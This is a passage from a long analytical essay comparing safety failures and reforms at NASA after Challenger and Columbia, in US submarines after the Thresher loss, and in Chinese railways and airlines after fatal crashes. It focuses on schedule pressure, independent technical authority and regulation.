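Nobody had invited a safety officer to the call. The Rogers Commission criticised Marshall for having its head of safety and reliability report to the director responsible for developing the hardware. At headquarters, the chief engineer oversaw safety for the whole agency with a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the Shuttle's maintenance, reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

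### Two estimates of the risk

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman examined NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' lowest figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one.

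At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in the 25 flights up to and including Challenger's last is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. At 1 in 100,000, it is 0.025%. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68.

Engineers also disagreed among themselves. The manufacturer's engineers estimated the risk of failure in the Shuttle's main engines at 1 in 10,000, while those at Marshall estimated it at 1 in 300. Past experience supported the higher estimates of risk. Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought careful inspection might bring the risk below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

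Feynman also objected to how managers used the O-ring tests. They claimed a "safety factor of three" because hot gas had burned only a third as far into a ring as it would take to make the ring fail. He compared this to claiming a threefold safety margin for a new bridge after a beam cracked a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge would have no such margin, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

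### Did managers knowingly gamble?

According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Rogers Commission found that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and had failed to prevent a predictable accident. A stronger explanation is that managers understood the danger and risked the crew's lives to protect the schedule, but the Commission did not go that far.

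The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation, the normalisation of deviance, in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history volume, describes this as a gradual process in which people come to treat an anomaly as normal. When an O-ring came back damaged, which the design did not allow, engineers studied the damage and concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety. Managers then approved the next flight through the official reviews. Its safe return seemed to confirm the analysis, and after that only worse damage caused concern.

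On this view, managers followed procedures and believed that the Shuttle was safe enough to fly. Dismissing them would do little good, because their successors would inherit the same reviews and the same idea of what damage was normal. Replacing or punishing managers would be a more promising remedy if they had knowingly gambled.

The history of the O-rings before 1986 fits Vaughan's explanation well. Even Boisjoly told the commission that test results had made him comfortable with continuing to fly in normal conditions. Mulloy had also imposed the launch restriction himself, which suggests he was not trying to hide the problem.

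Her explanation is less complete for the night before the launch, when engineers said plainly that the cold put the flight outside their experience. Managers overruled this specific warning under pressure from a customer. This does not prove that they expected a disaster, but the gradual acceptance of damage cannot explain why four managers excluded the engineers from the decision.

The House committee blamed poor technical judgement over several years more than poor communication. This matters because better reporting would not have helped if the officials who received it had also thought the damage acceptable.

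### What NASA changed after Challenger

The Shuttle did not fly again until September 1988, 32 months after the accident. NASA made several changes in that time:

- Engineers redesigned the booster joint with a third O-ring, heaters and a metal lip that stopped it from opening so far. An outside panel of experts reviewed the work.
- NASA set up a safety office at headquarters whose head reported directly to the agency's chief. It also gave more management posts to astronauts.
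- The Reagan administration took most commercial satellites off the Shuttle, and the military returned to ordinary rockets for many of its launches.

The last change dealt with the source of the schedule pressure. The commission had warned that relying on a single launcher created "relentless pressure" to fly more often. NASA explained in *Implementation of the Recommendations* that several actions had reduced the number of Shuttle flights the country needed. The National Academies estimated that the three remaining shuttles could sustain eight to ten flights a year under favourable conditions. NASA later added a fourth shuttle but never flew more than eight missions in a year.

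The new safety office was weaker than it looked. Its head could advise the agency's chief, but safety staff at the space centres still worked for the centres' directors, and the Shuttle programme paid for much of their work. A programme manager who needed to save money could therefore influence how much checking they did.

### How the pressure returned

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the later accident had similar causes. It concluded that the loss of Columbia was "not a random event" but a product of the programme's history and management. The organisational causes quoted in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* include years of limited resources, changing priorities and schedule pressure.

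The Shuttle's budget tightened within about five years of its return to flight. Between 1993 and 2002, cuts and inflation reduced the budget's purchasing power by about 40%. After dozens of successful flights, the post-Challenger reforms looked like an unnecessary expense. In 1995 a panel led by Christopher Kraft, a former director of NASA's Johnson Space Center, described the Shuttle as mature and reliable and argued that NASA had added too many safety checks after the accident. The following year NASA began to hand most of the Shuttle's daily operations to one contractor.

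A fixed launch date then added schedule pressure. In 2001 NASA admitted that the International Space Station would cost billions of dollars more than planned. To regain the confidence of the White House and Congress, it promised to complete a basic version of the station by launching a connecting module called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to that date. As of late 2002, NASA needed to complete ten flights in less than 16 months to meet it.

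The design rules did not allow pieces of the Shuttle's external fuel tank to break off and hit the spacecraft, but foam insulation had done so since the first flight. Because foam had never caused the loss of a shuttle, managers came to regard the damage as a maintenance problem, much as they had come to accept damage to the O-rings. In October 2002 a large piece struck a booster. Managers ordered a study but did not record the event as a formal anomaly, and they eventually set the study's deadline for after Columbia's next mission. Treating the foam as a threat to the crew could have delayed the flights leading up to Node 2.

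Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and a piece of foam hit its left wing 82 seconds later. Engineers asked for military images of the wing to find out whether the damage was serious, but managers cancelled the requests because nobody had shown that the images were essential. The engineers had to rely on a computer program calibrated with fragments hundreds of times smaller than the foam. Like the engineers at Thiokol, they were expected to prove that the spacecraft was unsafe.

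Safety staff attended the meetings but did not press the engineers' case. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven. The board later fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 40 cm across. It also found that NASA might have been able to rescue the crew with another shuttle if managers had discovered the damage early enough, though the attempt would have been difficult and dangerous.

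Normalisation of deviance explains much of this, but Vaughan wrote most of the board's chapter comparing the two accidents, so the chapter is not independent support for her theory. An email sent during the flight is also awkward for the theory. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, wrote that the earlier argument for flying despite the loss of foam had been "lousy", yet the programme continued to rely on it.

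NASA's redesigned booster joint worked on all 110 flights after Challenger, but the agency's caution about costs and schedules had faded by the mid-1990s. The joint was part of every booster, and managers would have had to spend money to remove it. A safety office, however, needs new funding every year, and when it succeeds in preventing accidents, another budget cut can seem harmless.

The board wanted a technical authority with its own budget and control over safety waivers, an idea based partly on the Navy's separation of technical decisions from cost and schedule. NASA adopted a version of this and began to inspect each shuttle's heat shield in orbit. But when flights resumed in July 2005, a large piece of foam again came off the tank, and NASA stopped flying for another year. By then President George W. Bush had decided to retire the Shuttle once the space station was finished.

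### A foreign rival or a date set at home

Engineers had chosen oxygen for the cabin mainly to save weight and keep the system simple, so competition with the Soviet Union explains that choice less well than it explains Apollo's deadline. But the competition probably did make managers less willing to stop and reconsider a system that had worked before. In 1965 Samuel Phillips, the general in charge of Apollo, found late deliveries, rising costs and poor workmanship at the company building the spacecraft, but work continued towards a first crewed flight in early 1967.

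Rivalry also helped NASA recover from the fire. Congress wanted to reach the Moon first and was willing to pay for the redesign. A strong desire to win therefore also provided money for safety work, whereas in race models safety usually slows a competitor down. It is unclear whether Congress would have been as patient if the Soviet programme had not had its own fatal accident three months later.

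Foreign competition played a smaller part in the Challenger accident. Europe's Ariane rocket was competing with the Shuttle for commercial satellites, and the American military wanted launches for the Cold War. But the target of 24 flights a year came mainly from NASA's promise to make the Shuttle economical, and it would have strained the programme even without a rival.

International rivalry explains almost nothing about the Columbia accident. Russia was by then a partner in the space station, and its Soyuz spacecraft carried crews there while the Shuttle was grounded. NASA had chosen the launch date for the Node 2 module to prove to its own government that it could control costs. It launched the module in October 2007, more than three and a half years late, and still completed the station.

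## American submarines after the loss of the Thresher

In the early 1960s the US Navy was rapidly expanding its submarine fleet in an arms race with the Soviet Union. Its annual shipbuilding programme grew from about $2.5 billion to $4.5 billion in four years. Over the same period, the limit on civilian staff at the Bureau of Ships, which set technical standards and audited the shipyards, fell from 3,800 to 3,100. These figures come from the Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963), the official investigation into the loss of the submarine Thresher. After the loss, the Navy made safety certification a condition of normal service at sea, although the arms race continued.

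Thresher entered service in August 1961. According to an official U.S. Navy history, it was the fastest, quietest and deepest-diving submarine any fleet had received. It could dive to about 400 metres, nearly twice as deep as earlier American submarines. The Navy already had permission to build 14 of the class and 11 similar submarines, so a design fault would have affected much of its future fleet. On 10 April 1963, during its first deep dive after nine months in Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, Thresher sank off Cape Cod with 129 people on board, 17 of them civilians.

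### The untested joints

Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints in pipes exposed to the full pressure of the sea. In such a joint, a melted silver alloy flows between two pieces of pipe and seals them. A bad joint could pass a pressure test and fail later. In November 1960 one had failed on the submarine Barbel at a depth of about 200 metres, and five other submarines, including Thresher, had also had serious failures.

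By 1962 shipyards could examine the joints with ultrasound. That August the Bureau of Ships told Portsmouth to keep at least one test team working throughout Thresher's stay and to test as many joints as possible. The team began with pipes that had no insulation. By 29 November it had tested 145 of the old joints and rejected 20 (13.8%). To continue, workers would have had to strip insulation from other pipes, and on 4 December the yard's managers decided against it. They told Thresher's captain about the decision but did not tell the bureau.

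*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), his testimony to Congress, estimated from this result that more than 400 joints could have been substandard. The estimate is rough because the team had tested the joints that were easiest to reach, not a random sample. Portsmouth had also recently tested 322 joints on the submarine Skipjack and rejected 22.5% of them, but it did not report this to the bureau. Captain John Guerry, a witness from the yard, told the court he didn't believe the Skipjack result had made managers worry about Thresher.

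Many senior officers trusted the old joints because they had survived more than 40 trips to full depth and tests with explosives. NASA's managers later reasoned similarly about the Shuttle's O-rings. The officers also knew that more ultrasonic testing would delay the submarine's return to the fleet, according to a volunteer research team writing for the U.S. Naval Institute. Managers stopped the tests, but Thresher stayed in the yard for another four months. In all, the yard postponed the completion date five times and used more than 100,000 working days on repairs, after planning for 35,000.

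### Seven minutes

The court could not establish exactly what happened, but it thought this sequence the most probable:

1. A pipe or fitting failed in the engine room and left a hole between 5 and 13 cm wide. Seawater came in under enormous pressure.
2. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down automatically. Thresher lost its main engines.
3. The crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air. Moisture in the air froze on strainers in the pipes and blocked the flow. When the court ordered a test on a sister ship, the strainers froze within 30 seconds, as Martin, a naval officer who took part in the search for Thresher, recounts.
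4. The submarine sank until its hull collapsed, about seven minutes after the first sign of trouble with the reactor's cooling pumps.

The crew had little chance of stopping a leak in that time. In a dockside drill less than two weeks earlier, they had needed 20 minutes to isolate a simulated one.

Some experts doubt that a pipe burst. Bruce Rule, who analysed underwater sound recordings for the court, later said they lacked the noise he would expect from major flooding. The volunteer team, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, thinks that smaller leaks made the submarine too heavy and that it sank when it lost power. A spokesperson told The Independent that the Navy still stands by the court's conclusions. In both accounts Thresher took on water and had no reliable way to surface without its reactor, so both call for similar remedies.

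The court blamed no individual. It attributed the poor standards to rapid technical change and the "accelerated pace of the submarine program", and found that no Navy organisation was responsible solely for submarine safety. Rear Admiral Brockett, who headed the Bureau of Ships, told Congress that the Navy had moved too fast on military capability and that safety had not kept up.

### What a submarine needs before it can dive

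The Navy immediately limited all its submarines to a depth of about 150 metres. This kept them at sea but gave up much of their diving ability in the middle of the Cold War. In June 1963 the Navy created the Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE), and it issued the certification rules that December.

SUBSAFE exists only to keep water out of the submarine and to make sure it can surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and the reactor. Engineers draw a boundary around the hull, pipes, valves and other parts that serve these purposes, and SUBSAFE's strict rules apply only inside it.

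1. The Navy writes the safety requirements into the contract for building or overhauling the submarine.
2. Workers record the materials, welds and tests for each critical part and sign for what they did. A part without this evidence cannot be certified, however good the work. The Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine.
3. The shipyard and a Navy supervisor each confirm in writing that the work meets the requirements. Auditors check a sample of the records and the installed equipment.
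4. The programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official, who can approve the submarine for sea trials.
5. After the trials, officials review the evidence again before they allow unrestricted service.

The rules still apply after a system is certified, so anyone who opens it has to record the work and show that the system is fit for use again.

The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule but cannot waive a technical requirement. Only the technical authority, a separate group of engineers that sets the standards, can do that. A third office audits the work. Representatives of the technical authority and the audit office attend when the manager presents the evidence, and any of the three parties can halt certification until a problem is resolved. At NASA, by contrast, Lawrence Mulloy managed the Shuttle's boosters and also approved the waivers for their joints.

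The separation has limits, because all three offices belong to the same naval command. After an overhaul, the official who signs the certificate also heads the directorate in which the safety auditors work. If the Navy's leaders want to lower the standard, there is no outside regulator to appeal to. But many senior managers and designers go along on sea trials, which gives them a personal reason to be careful.

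SUBSAFE also weakened with time. In the mid-1980s audits found mistakes in certified systems, and a panel of experienced engineers concluded that past success had led to complacency. Staff had begun to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements, as the court had criticised Portsmouth for doing in 1963. The Navy had made the audit office independent in 1985, and the loss of Challenger in January 1986 made the review more urgent. Unlike NASA, the Navy discovered the decline before another disaster. Every year it trains staff with the story of Thresher and a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

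### Rickover's control of the reactors

The Navy already had an organisation with strong stop authority, Naval Reactors, but it covered only the nuclear part of the submarine. Hyman Rickover founded it in 1948 and led it for more than three decades. SUBSAFE divides power between separate offices, whereas Rickover controlled reactor design, construction standards and the choice of officers to run the reactors. Admiral Bowman, a later director, told Congress that a culture of safety had kept the organisation successful for 55 years (*Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*).

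Rickover's power allowed him to act quickly. After a brazed joint failed in a small pipe on Thresher in May 1961, he ordered welded joints for all nuclear systems exposed to seawater. Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?* points out that the rest of the submarine did not get the same treatment. Seawater from a non-nuclear pipe could still disable the electrical equipment the reactor needed.

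Strict control in one area could also cause problems elsewhere. Rickover testified that a reactor held enough heat after a shutdown to drive the submarine to the surface. He had approved a procedure for using that heat on one missile submarine, but the procedure for Thresher required the crew to shut off the steam. The chief of naval personnel told the court that Rickover's selectiveness had left the Navy short of qualified commanders, though he respected the reasons for it. Thresher's captain and second-in-command were both new, and neither had served on a deep-diving submarine like it.

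Such an organisation depends heavily on its head, because the authority to overrule a careless shipyard could also be used to overrule a careful engineer. Directors have had eight-year terms since 1982, which gives them some protection from officials who want faster results.

### The record since 1963

Sullivan counts 16 American submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. Walsh (2023) dates all 16 to before the loss of the Thresher. Since then the Navy has lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men on board. The Navy has never lost a submarine with a SUBSAFE certificate.

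The long-term average exaggerates the improvement, because losses had already become less frequent. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963 the Navy lost three submarines, or one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about seven more by 2003. Apart from the Thresher, one was lost to a battery fire and one to a collision, which SUBSAFE was not designed to prevent. The programme therefore probably explains part of the improvement, but better training and newer submarines may also have contributed.

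The Navy counts Scorpion separately because it had no SUBSAFE certificate. Sullivan adds that, according to the evidence, the programme would not have prevented the loss, though the cause remains disputed. Leaving Scorpion out is reasonable when judging how safe certified submarines are. But the Navy was still sending an uncertified submarine to sea five years after Thresher sank, which counts against the claim that certification became a requirement for the whole fleet at once.

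The Soviet navy was in the same arms race and had a worse record. Fires or explosions sank three of its nuclear submarines, K-8 in 1970, K-219 in 1986 and Komsomolets in 1989, while the United States lost none in those years. K-429 is a better comparison for judging SUBSAFE, which does not deal with fire. It sank on a test dive in June 1983 when water entered through its open ventilation system, killing 16 men. Its captain had reportedly objected to sailing with a hastily assembled crew, but his superiors sent him anyway. The two navies' records suggest that the arms race did not force both sides to accept the same risks, though their designs, crews and shipyards also differed.

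### Thirty years of false steel tests

SUBSAFE relies on written evidence, and in one case much of that evidence was false. A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, which Bradken bought in 2008, made steel castings for submarine hulls. The steel had to be strong and tough enough to survive a collision. According to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), the foundry produced castings for 30 years, and many of them had failed laboratory tests, but its director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, changed the results.

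Investigators found false results for more than 240 batches, nearly half of the high-strength steel that Bradken had made for Navy submarines, HeraldNet reports. The fraud was discovered in May 2017 because a laboratory employee noticed altered test cards. There is no evidence that management knew before then, according to Naval Today. Bradken paid $10.8 million to settle the government's civil claims.

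Prosecutors did not allege that any part had failed, but the Navy had to pay for extra checks and maintenance. The case also makes the safety record weaker evidence that certification works, because some submarines may have been certified partly on false tests and stayed safe because their designs allowed for weak material. An auditor who compares a test card with the standard will find nothing wrong if someone has changed the number on the card. To catch such fraud, the Navy would have to test samples of the steel or compare the certificates with the laboratory's original data.

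### Should others copy the Navy?

NASA had started studying the Navy's methods before it lost Columbia. In August 2002, officials from both organisations set up the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange, which finished its *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), on SUBSAFE, that December. In January 2003, 40 people from the Navy's engineering command spent a week at Kennedy Space Center learning how NASA checked the Shuttle, and Columbia took off on the fourth day of their visit.

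*The Accident's Organizational Causes*, a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, presented SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors as models. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop work at the first hint of a problem, but the board found that the agency did not behave this way. The Navy had clear requirements that it rarely waived, staff who studied past accidents, and engineers who did not answer to programme managers on technical questions. The board valued these features because the Navy, like NASA, ran complex machines in which one failure could kill a whole crew.

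In a meeting transcript published by the Department of Energy, a speaker from the Navy's Naval Reactors programme warned that its lessons might not transfer to organisations with different missions, cultures, leadership or experience.

SUBSAFE deals with a narrow and well-understood hazard. Engineers know the water pressure at any depth and can test a pipe against it. With a new technology, they may not know which parts the safety rules should cover. But the Navy wrote its rules without knowing exactly why Thresher sank, and changed them 37 times over the next 11 years. It also required a way to recover when other precautions failed, which is useful even if nobody can predict the first fault.

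The Navy was also the only customer for American nuclear submarines. It could put the same requirements into every contract, and no shipyard could sell a less carefully tested submarine to another buyer. NASA had similar power over the Shuttle's contractors, so this does not explain why NASA's safety system was weaker. Having a single buyer matters more in comparisons with technologies that companies sell to many customers. Even a sole buyer may depend on a few suppliers, as the Navy did on Bradken, and find it hard to drop one that breaks the rules.

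The last objection is that SUBSAFE is expensive, because it needs inspectors, decades of records and time in the shipyard. Sullivan didn't give Congress a total cost, but he explained how hard it was to keep enough engineers. After 1998 his command hired more than 1,000 engineers but gained only 300 overall, and he still worried that staff cuts would leave too few to check the work. A programme with a shrinking budget would find SUBSAFE difficult to copy.

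Some of the most important changes, however, were cheap. In the two years before Thresher sank, Portsmouth more than doubled its direct spending on quality assurance, to $2.8 million. Yet its inspectors did not report directly to the shipyard's commander and could not suspend workers who ignored procedures. The court wanted the inspectors to report directly to the commander and suggested letting them suspend workers temporarily.

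## Chinese railways and airlines after fatal crashes

The Chinese state owns the railways and the largest airlines, and both grew very quickly. In July 2011, a high-speed rail collision near the city of Wenzhou killed 40 people. By then the airlines, which had earlier had a long run of crashes, had one of the world's lower fatal accident rates. The same party governed both sectors, so the political system alone cannot explain the difference. This complicates the argument that China's record of disasters predicts AI accidents.

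### A ministry that set the pace and the rules

China's railways had fallen behind the economy by the 1990s, and officials feared losing passengers to roads and airlines. Between 1997 and 2007 the Ministry of Railways raised train speeds in six rounds (Xiao, 2024, *Conceiving Chinese Speed*). It then turned to high-speed lines. Its plans for 2011–2015 included 30,000 km of new railway of all kinds and 2.8 trillion yuan of investment (about $430 billion at the time), according to the Zhengzhou Evening News (2011).

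The ministry wrote the technical standards, supervised new equipment and owned the 18 regional bureaus that ran the trains. Li, Tang and colleagues describe these overlapping duties in *A Hybrid Human and Organisational Analysis Method for Railway Accidents*. Safety officials who held up a signalling system for more tests would have delayed their own ministry's building programme.

An earlier collision between two ordinary trains killed 72 people in Shandong province in April 2008, and journalists asked whether the speed campaigns had made the railways more dangerous. Liu Zhijun, the minister since 2003 and a keen promoter of high-speed rail, kept his post until February 2011, when the government removed him during a corruption inquiry. The Carnegie Endowment puts the bribes exposed in railway projects at $152 million.

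### How a failed fuse led to a collision

On the evening of 23 July 2011, two delayed trains, D3115 and D301, were heading for Fuzhou on the same track during a thunderstorm. Railway Gazette and Li et al. both reconstruct the accident from the official report.

1. Lightning blew a fuse in the signalling equipment at Wenzhou South station. Safe equipment would have turned the signals red when it lost its data. This equipment kept using its last reading, taken when the track was empty, and a signal stayed green.
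2. The storm also damaged a track circuit, which detects trains through an electric current in the rails. The dispatcher told D3115's driver to continue by sight at less than 20 km/h if he met red signals. The faulty circuit then made the train stop automatically, and the driver could not restart it for more than seven minutes.
3. The driver called the dispatcher six times, and the station called the driver three times. None of the calls got through.
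4. The dispatcher, who worked 12-hour shifts, was handling at least ten trains. His display showed a clear track, so he sent D301 after D3115.
5. D3115 got moving again, reached a working track circuit and reappeared on the display. Staff tried to warn D301 by radio, but less than a minute later it ran into D3115 at 99 km/h. Four of its coaches fell off a viaduct.

Li and colleagues found that the dispatcher had trusted the equipment to fail safely. They also found that D3115's driver answered to both the dispatcher and the station operator at that point on the line, because the emergency rules did not clearly divide authority between the two.

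### Approval before testing

The Beijing Review (2011) reported that the signalling equipment, the LKD2-T1, had been in use since September 2009. Its designers worked for a subsidiary of the state-owned China Railway Signal & Communication Corporation. According to Han in the International Railway Journal, investigators found that the designers had not set up a formal development team or tested the finished product properly, and that the ministry had let the station install it before it had been tested enough.

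*Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (Xin, 2011) reports that the ministry had also broken its own rules on bidding and technical examination. These rules could have kept the equipment from being used, but the officials responsible for applying them worked for the body that wanted the line open. On American submarines, by contrast, a programme manager cannot waive a technical requirement.

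In *Application of CAST and STPA to railroad safety in China*, a 2012 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Dong found no clear policy on how to choose between performance and safety. Nobody had analysed the hazards systematically, and the safety requirements were vague. Dong recommended a separate train safety authority with power over both engineering and operations.

### Buried wreckage and public anger

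Soon after the crash, workers pushed the front of a train and other damaged parts into a pit beside the viaduct. When reporters challenged the official explanation, the ministry's spokesman, Wang Yongping, said he believed it whether or not they did. The ministry dismissed him three weeks later.

A railway employee told the Zhengzhou Evening News that rescuers at Wenzhou had needed room for heavy machinery and that crews had also buried wreckage after the 2008 collision. But in 2008 crews had waited until investigators had collected evidence. Within days of the Wenzhou crash, officials moved the wreckage to a nearby station for examination. The inquiry later concluded that workers had stopped before burying anything vital.

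The rescue caused as much anger. Newspapers reported that the search had stopped after eight hours, and rescuers then found a little girl alive 21 hours after the crash. The inquiry called the reports a misunderstanding, saying the search had stopped only under the viaduct and had continued on top of it. It still criticised the ministry for how it handled the rescue and how slowly it released information.

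People used Weibo, a Chinese social network, to share pictures and attack the ministry. Xiao quotes the blogger Tong Dahuan, who begged China to "stop your flying pace, wait for your people". Officials raised the compensation for each death from 500,000 to 915,000 yuan after talks with relatives. But the government also suppressed criticism. *Design Flaws Cited in Deadly Train Crash in China* (LaFraniere, 2011) reports that the online outrage died down only after the authorities intervened.

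In *工程传播视野中的重大工程事故及其应急管理*, Zhang (2019) examines how officials communicated after the crash and blames fragmentary information for the spread of rumours and the loss of public trust. Zhang recommends an open, anonymous system for reporting accidents. Such a system might also help before an accident, since a signalling engineer could report a fault without going through the ministry.

### Who took the blame

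The State Council set up an inquiry the day after the collision, and Premier Wen Jiabao promised it would be swift and open. The inquiry missed its legal deadline of 20 November, as The Independent reported, and published its findings on 28 December. The investigators cleared both drivers and held 54 people responsible.

The investigators assigned the main leadership responsibility to Liu Zhijun and Zhang Shuguang, the ministry's former deputy chief engineer. Both had lost their posts before the crash. Ma Cheng, the head of the signalling company, shared the blame but had died of a heart attack in August. The serving minister, Sheng Guangzu, had to criticise himself at a State Council meeting and kept his job. In 2013 a court gave Liu a suspended death sentence for bribery and abuse of power.

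Radio Free Asia's *Anger Over Crash Report* describes internet users who thought the government was still evading responsibility. They had reason to be suspicious, because the most senior people blamed were also the easiest to blame. Even so, the official crash report was far more candid than the Soviet account of Chernobyl in 1986. Within about five months of the crash, the investigators had identified the design fault and the ministry's part in approving it.

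### Slower trains, and what the cuts could achieve

Some of the speed cuts that people associate with the Wenzhou crash came before it. In April 2011 Sheng announced that the fastest trains would run at 300 km/h instead of 350 from July (Xin, 2011, *Fast trains to run at reduced speed*). The Carnegie Endowment links this decision to fears that corruption had compromised safety. A deputy minister denied this link before the crash, citing energy use and wear on trains and track, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trains slowed 'to boost efficiency'*.

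| Type of line | Cut announced before the crash (April 2011) | Cut announced after the crash (August 2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for 350 km/h | 350 to 300 km/h | 350 to 300 km/h, where trains still ran faster |
| Designed for 250 km/h | None | 250 to 200 km/h |
| Older lines upgraded to 200 km/h | None | 200 to 160 km/h |

The August figures come from *Bullet trains told to reduce speed* (Wang, 2011). The main new element was the reduction on slower lines such as the one at Wenzhou. With the same brakes, a train travelling at 200 km/h needs 36% less distance to stop than one at 250 km/h, because stopping distance rises with the square of speed. But D301 was travelling at only 99 km/h when it hit the other train, and a lower speed limit would not have corrected a signal that showed green when it should have shown red. The ministry also recalled the faulty equipment, which dealt with the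 cause more directly.

The State Council suspended approvals for new railway projects and ordered safety checks on lines in service and under construction. AFP's *China suspends new railway projects after crash* (2011) reported a halt to all new construction projects, but the statement it quoted referred to examination and approval. Building did stop on many lines, and the ministry planned to invest 400 billion yuan in 2012, which was 15% less than in 2011 and below the average of 560 billion a year implied by the five-year plan.

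Safety was only one reason for the slowdown. The ministry owed 2.1 trillion yuan by mid-2011, almost 50% more than at the end of 2009. Yang and Cao (2012), in *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?*, describe a financing crisis that had also slowed construction, but they expected the main plan to survive. It did, and the high-speed network grew to about 19,000 km by the end of 2015 and more than 45,000 km by the end of 2023.

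### A separate regulator and a return to 350 km/h

In March 2013 the national legislature abolished the Ministry of Railways. A new state company took over the trains and the debts, and a National Railway Administration under the Ministry of Transport took over safety regulation. The split broadly followed Dong's advice, though the government also wanted to deal with debt and corruption. It is hard to tell whether the collision alone would have ended the ministry.

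*高速铁路安全防护管理办法* (2020), the Chinese Ministry of Transport's rules on protecting high-speed lines, makes the new administration responsible for supervising their safety nationwide. *铁路设备质量安全监督管理办法* (2023), the ministry's rules on railway equipment, requires firms that make signalling software and control equipment to have a licence. A regulator that does not run the trains would now oversee the designers of the LKD2-T1. The regulator is not fully separate from the company, because both answer to the central government. Sheng, the last railway minister, became the company's first head.

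On 21 September 2017 a new type of train, the Fuxing, began running between Beijing and Shanghai at 350 km/h. The ministry had tested the line for that speed before it opened in 2011, so the change restored the intended speed, which suggests that the government had always regarded the earlier speed cut as temporary. Xiao argues that officials responded to criticism of the railways' experts by giving experts a larger role as managers of risk.

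The public record shows no passenger deaths in a high-speed collision or derailment between the Wenzhou crash and the end of 2023, though a driver died in June 2022 when his train hit a landslide in Guizhou province. If such accidents had continued to kill passengers about once every four years, the rate up to Wenzhou, the chance of 12 years without one would have been about 5%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, especially as traffic grew several times over, but the earlier rate is based on a single accident. Ordinary railways remain more dangerous for staff. In June 2021 a train killed nine track workers in Gansu province.

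### Airlines that grew too fast

Chinese airlines faced similar schedule pressure two decades earlier. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) ran the country's only airline until the late 1980s, when the government split the airline into competing companies. Passenger numbers rose by 30% in 1992. The Los Angeles Times' *China's Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety* quotes a Chinese newspaper that blamed that year's crashes on airlines that had expanded hurriedly and made pilots fly overtime.

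In June 1994 an airliner broke up near Xi'an because mechanics had cross-connected two channels of its autopilot. All 160 people on board died. The CAAC announced a safety crackdown the next month. Lewis, in Flight International, counts seven crashes and more than 500 deaths in the two years before the crackdown, and one accident with 35 deaths in the three years after.

The improvement did not last. A crash in 1999 killed 61 people, and two in the spring of 2002 killed 241, although investigators blamed the second 2002 crash on a passenger who started a fire. As at NASA after Challenger, a few good years were weak evidence that safety had permanently improved.

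### What changed after 2002

In 2002 the government appointed Yang Yuanyuan, a former pilot, to lead the CAAC. The agency gave up ownership of the main airlines that year, more than a decade before a similar change in the railways. The airlines still belonged to the state, but no longer to the safety regulator that might have to ground them.

The regulator kept unusually strong powers over growth, including which airlines to license, which aircraft they could buy and how many flights an airport could handle. After a crash at Baotou killed 55 people in November 2004, it grounded all jets of the same type in China. In 2007 it suspended applications for new airlines until 2010 and reduced flights at Beijing's main airport. A press feature of October 2007, reposted on Wenxuecity, attributes the improvement in safety to the regulator's willingness to slow growth, strict enforcement and foreign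 help.

The aviation specialist Zheng Lei, quoted by the Chinese business school CKGSB, thinks these safety limits may even be too strict because they restrict flights at airports. Yet the market grew by more than 15% a year for over a decade. A regulator can evidently slow an industry at its most dangerous moments and still let it grow.

Much of the help came from the United States. American officials gave a Chinese delegation a five-week course and then offered paid technical assistance, according to Kraus (2010), the historian of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). New York University's Marron Institute regards the turnaround as a case of copying good rules and enforcing them. Boeing and Airbus had a commercial reason to help, since China was becoming one of their largest markets and a crash could put passengers off flying.

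### Did access to foreign routes force the change?

Aviation has a kind of conditionality that Chinese railways have never faced, because an airline needs another country's permission to land there.

- Since 1992 the FAA has assessed whether foreign regulators meet international standards. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States.
- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has carried out compulsory audits of national regulators since 1999. It cannot ground an airline, but other governments can act on its findings.
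- The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006.
- The airlines' trade association, IATA, requires its members to pass a safety audit, and many airlines expect the same of partners whose flights they sell.

China wanted its airlines to fly abroad, so it had good reason to pass foreign safety checks, but the evidence that this pressure caused the improvement is indirect. According to Kraus, agreements in 1999, 2004 and 2007 expanded routes between China and the United States. The first came during the run of crashes, so the United States did not wait for a good safety record before expanding access. Neither the United States nor the EU appears to have barred mainland China's main airlines on safety grounds.

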